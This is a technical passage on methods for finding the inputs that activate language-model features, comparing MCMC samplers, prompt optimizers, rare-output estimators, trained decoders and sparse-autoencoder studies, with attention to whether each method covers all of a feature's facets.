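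The sampler picks a position at random, proposes the other language's word and applies the accept/reject rule. Starting from the English sentence, the edits most likely to be accepted change the first or last word, as in "le old bridge is closed". The sampler proposes one of these two edits 40% of the time and accepts it with probability e⁻¹², or 6 × 10⁻⁶. The boundary between the languages then moves randomly, and it reaches the far end of the sentence before returning to where it started only one time in five. Getting from English to French therefore takes about 2 million steps on average.

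Better single-token proposals would help only to a limited extent. Under this kind of accept/reject rule, the chain moves between any two texts equally often in each direction in the long run, so from the English sentence it can't move to a given mixed text with probability above e⁻¹². Even the best sampler of this kind would need at least 80,000 steps on average. Real text has more routes between the languages, such as through names that are the same in both, so the barrier may be lower.

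Four chains that start in English and run for 20,000 steps each have a 96% chance of never reaching French. If two chains start in each language instead, R-hat can reveal the problem, depending on which quantity is monitored. The table shows hypothetical chains that produce longer texts about bridges and stay in their starting language.

| Monitored quantity | R-hat |
|---|---|
| Activation, if it is the same in both languages | 1.00 |
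| Number of tokens, if the mean is 20 in English and 26 in French, with standard deviation 6 | 1.15 |
| Topic indicator: 1 if the text is about a bridge | Undefined, because it never varies |
| Language indicator: 1 if the text is in French | Infinite |
| Embedding coordinate that separates the languages by 6 standard deviations | 3.6 |
| Embedding coordinate that is the same for a text and its translation | 1.00 |

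Length is easy to record, and here it happens to give a warning. Choosing an embedding takes more care for text than for images, because one designed to place translations close together would hide the difference between languages. Whether that difference matters depends on the claim. French examples contradict "this feature detects the English word *bridge*" but not "this feature detects bridges".

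When all four chains start in English, the language indicator is always 0, so its R-hat is undefined, while the R-hat values for the quantities that do vary look fine. Vehtari and colleagues advise starting chains from diverse points. Random token strings are poor starting points for the same reason that random noise images are. Real sentences in several languages and on several topics would be better.

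Lambert and Vehtari's classifier can also use text embeddings. But an unrelated name that stays in the sentence for hundreds of steps could skew the classifier's results, as an incidental background could with images.

### Rewriting more than one token

A sampler can cross between languages more easily if it rewrites longer stretches of text. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, did this with a small model that writes children's stories, to study unusual outputs such as very hard-to-read stories. At each step, their sampler cuts the text at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. They tracked a readability score and its running average along the chain, and either would also work for computing R-hat.

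If the prior itself generates the endings, its probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio. For texts of equal length, the rule becomes

min(1, exp(β(f(x′) − f(x))))

Every proposal is then about as fluent as the model's normal output. If the cut falls at the beginning, the new text can be in any language. Suppose the model mentions a bridge in one of every 1,000 texts, a tenth of those are in French, and one cut in five falls at the beginning. The sampler then proposes a French text that mentions a bridge roughly once every 50,000 steps, whereas crossing word by word takes 2 million steps. For a feature that only one text in a million activates, the same calculation gives 50 million steps.

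A sampler could also propose a translation of the whole text, but only into languages the researcher has thought to include.

### Searching for the strongest prompt

As with images, the first methods for finding activating text were optimizers. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues maximized f(x) − λH(x), where H(x) is the average negative log probability per token, which is lower for more fluent text. Their method keeps eight prompts, each with a different λ. In each iteration, it uses gradients to find promising token replacements, makes 32 one-token variations of each prompt, and keeps the best text for each λ. It stops after 300 iterations.

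They ran it 60 times, from different random prompts, on one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily have missed the neuron's strongest responses. Together, the runs showed that the neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish word "ejemplo". These phrases accounted for almost all prompts with activations above 5, but many other kinds of prompt produced activations up to 5. As with CaffeNet's face neuron, the facets depend on the activation range.

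The Spanish response also shows how much a prior can reduce the chance of finding a response. The listed "ejemplo" prompt has H = 9.66, compared with 3.48 for one of the "for example" prompts, a difference of about 74 in log probability over 12 tokens. The two activations are nearly equal, so at β = 1 the soft target would make the "ejemplo" prompt about e⁻⁷⁴ times as probable as the "for example" prompt. A sampler would be very unlikely to produce this "ejemplo" prompt, though a fluent Spanish sentence might be much more probable.

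### Comparing a text sampler with known probabilities

The best test of MCMC on language-model inputs comes from a slightly different problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often random input makes a model choose a particular next token. One of their methods samples from

p(x)exp(Mₜ(x)/T)

where p is the distribution of inputs and Mₜ(x) is the score the model gives to token t. This is the soft target with an output score in place of a feature's activation.

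They found the true probabilities by brute force, running 2³² (about 4 billion) random inputs of each of eight types through small language models with one, two and four layers. For most combinations of model and input type, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The sampler ran 32 chains, each with a fixed burn-in of 1,024 steps followed by 2,048 more, and reweighted the draws to estimate how common each target was in the original distribution.

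The loss for each estimate is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table compares the sampler's average loss with that of the best constant guess, for inputs made of random English or Spanish tokens.

| Model | English: sampler | English: constant | Spanish: sampler | Spanish: constant |
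|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.70 | 1.91 | 2.15 | 2.61 |
| 2 layers | 1.45 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.54 |
| 4 layers | 1.31 | 2.70 | 2.19 | 2.64 |

The sampler reduced the loss by 31% to 63% for English but only 9% to 17% for Spanish. A researcher who had tested it only on English would have trusted it far too much. Even these results make the sampler look better than it is, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. They did this because the methods often returned zero, for which the loss is infinite.

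Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest targets on the same benchmark. A zero means that none of the recorded inputs produced the target token, which is equivalent to missing a facet completely. R-hat might not detect this.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative samples the model's internal activation vectors instead of tokens. It starts with a population of vectors, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the survivors and moves the copies with Langevin steps and an accept/reject rule. It then raises the threshold for survival and repeats. Multiplying the surviving fractions gives an estimate of the target's probability, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ becomes about 30 successive events, each with probability one half. The estimates were centered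 closer to the true values than those of the strongest earlier method based on activation vectors, but their errors varied more between targets.

Some estimates were still far too low, particularly for strings of hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to a poor prior over activation vectors, not to insufficient mixing, so better convergence would not have fixed them. The method also has a drawback for visualization, because its samples are unreadable vectors that may not correspond to any text.

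Both studies use input distributions in which tokens are independent of one another, so fluency doesn't restrict how chains move between inputs. Sampling realistic text is probably harder, because a chain moving from English to French would have to pass through unlikely mixtures of the two.

### Drawing from a trained decoder

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, avoided Markov chains altogether. They studied the whole vector of activations at one place in a network and looked for every input whose vector lies within a distance ε of a chosen one. The procedure has four steps:

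1. Run many inputs through the network and record their vectors.
2. Train a second network, the decoder, to reproduce each input from its vector.
3. Give the decoder the chosen vector and let it generate inputs.
4. Run these through the original network and keep those whose vectors lie within ε.

The last step ensures that every input kept belongs to the set, but not that these inputs represent the whole set. To test this, Huang and colleagues used a network that adds three-digit numbers, which has only 810,000 possible inputs. For eight randomly chosen vectors, they calculated the decoder's probability of generating each input. No input within ε had a disproportionately low probability. Sampling at a higher temperature, or adding noise to the vector, made the probabilities more even. This is much stronger evidence of coverage than exists for any of the image methods, but the test requires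 listing every possible input, which nobody can do for sentences.

Another of their examples shows how narrow sampling can mislead. At the plus sign, no two inputs had vectors more than 0.0184 apart, so for "982 + 347" with ε = 0.1, the set contained every possible input. Replacing the vector with its average barely affected the network's answers. But the closest generated inputs began with numbers such as 985 and 986, which on their own suggest that the vector encodes the first two digits. A wider sample included 180 and 402.

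Draws from a decoder are independent, so they need no burn-in and have no mixing problem. Their ESS equals the number of draws, and R-hat between batches is close to 1 whatever the decoder has learned. If a decoder for the bridge feature had learned only from English text, 10,000 draws would pass both checks even though none contained any French.

Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages such gaps, because the decoder's loss is high on any group of inputs it ignores. The argument holds for groups that are common in the training data. But a group that makes up one in a million examples hardly affects the average loss, and an absent group doesn't affect it at all.

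Good–Turing estimation is still useful because it suits independent draws, although it estimates only what the decoder would produce with more sampling. Comparing with held-out text is easier than with MCMC, because the decoder gives an exact probability for any text. A researcher can take a French sentence that activates the feature and calculate how likely the decoder is to generate it, without waiting for it to appear. If the decoder's average log probability per token is −3 for held-out English sentences and −9 for French ones, a 20-token French sentence is e⁻¹²⁰ times as likely as an English one of the same length, so the decoder has effectively missed French.

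The exact probabilities also give importance weights, which can correct the sample proportions to match the soft target if the decoder covers all of it.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Much recent work on language models studies features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. These directions tend to match single concepts more often than neurons do, but coverage still matters, because a researcher who has seen only English examples of the bridge feature would describe it too narrowly.

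Prompt optimizers for feature visualization are still designed mainly to produce high activation. *ContextBench* (2025) tests methods on 205 features, chosen to vary in properties such as how often they are active. The task is to write fluent text that activates each feature as strongly as possible. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that the optimizer's success depended strongly on the starting prompt. Its method therefore keeps ten prompts in three groups that don't replace one another, partly to provide diverse examples, and stops after 25 iterations. But if each group has a 10% chance of ending up at a particular facet, there is a 73% chance that all three miss it.

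Other researchers ask a language model to write the examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave 15 texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, asked for ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer. Poorly generated texts did not explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of a sample of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

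This test shows whether a feature responds to everything its examples suggest, but coverage also requires knowing what else it responds to. Tian and colleagues checked that the new texts were varied by measuring how many consecutive tokens they shared. About 28% of pairs shared at least two consecutive tokens, versus 18% of pairs of real examples. Low overlap is a weak sign of coverage, because ten sentences about bridges can share hardly any phrases and still all be in English. The method also excludes features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens.

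*SAEExplainer* (2026) generates test sentences from a written description of the feature, using a prompt that requires diversity and coverage of "different aspects and variations". The sentences can vary only within that description, so they are unlikely to reveal a response that the description leaves out.

For the bridge feature, a direct experiment would be more informative than any of these measures. A researcher could translate the 15 known examples into several languages and run them through the model. That would show which of those languages the feature responds to, without any sampling.
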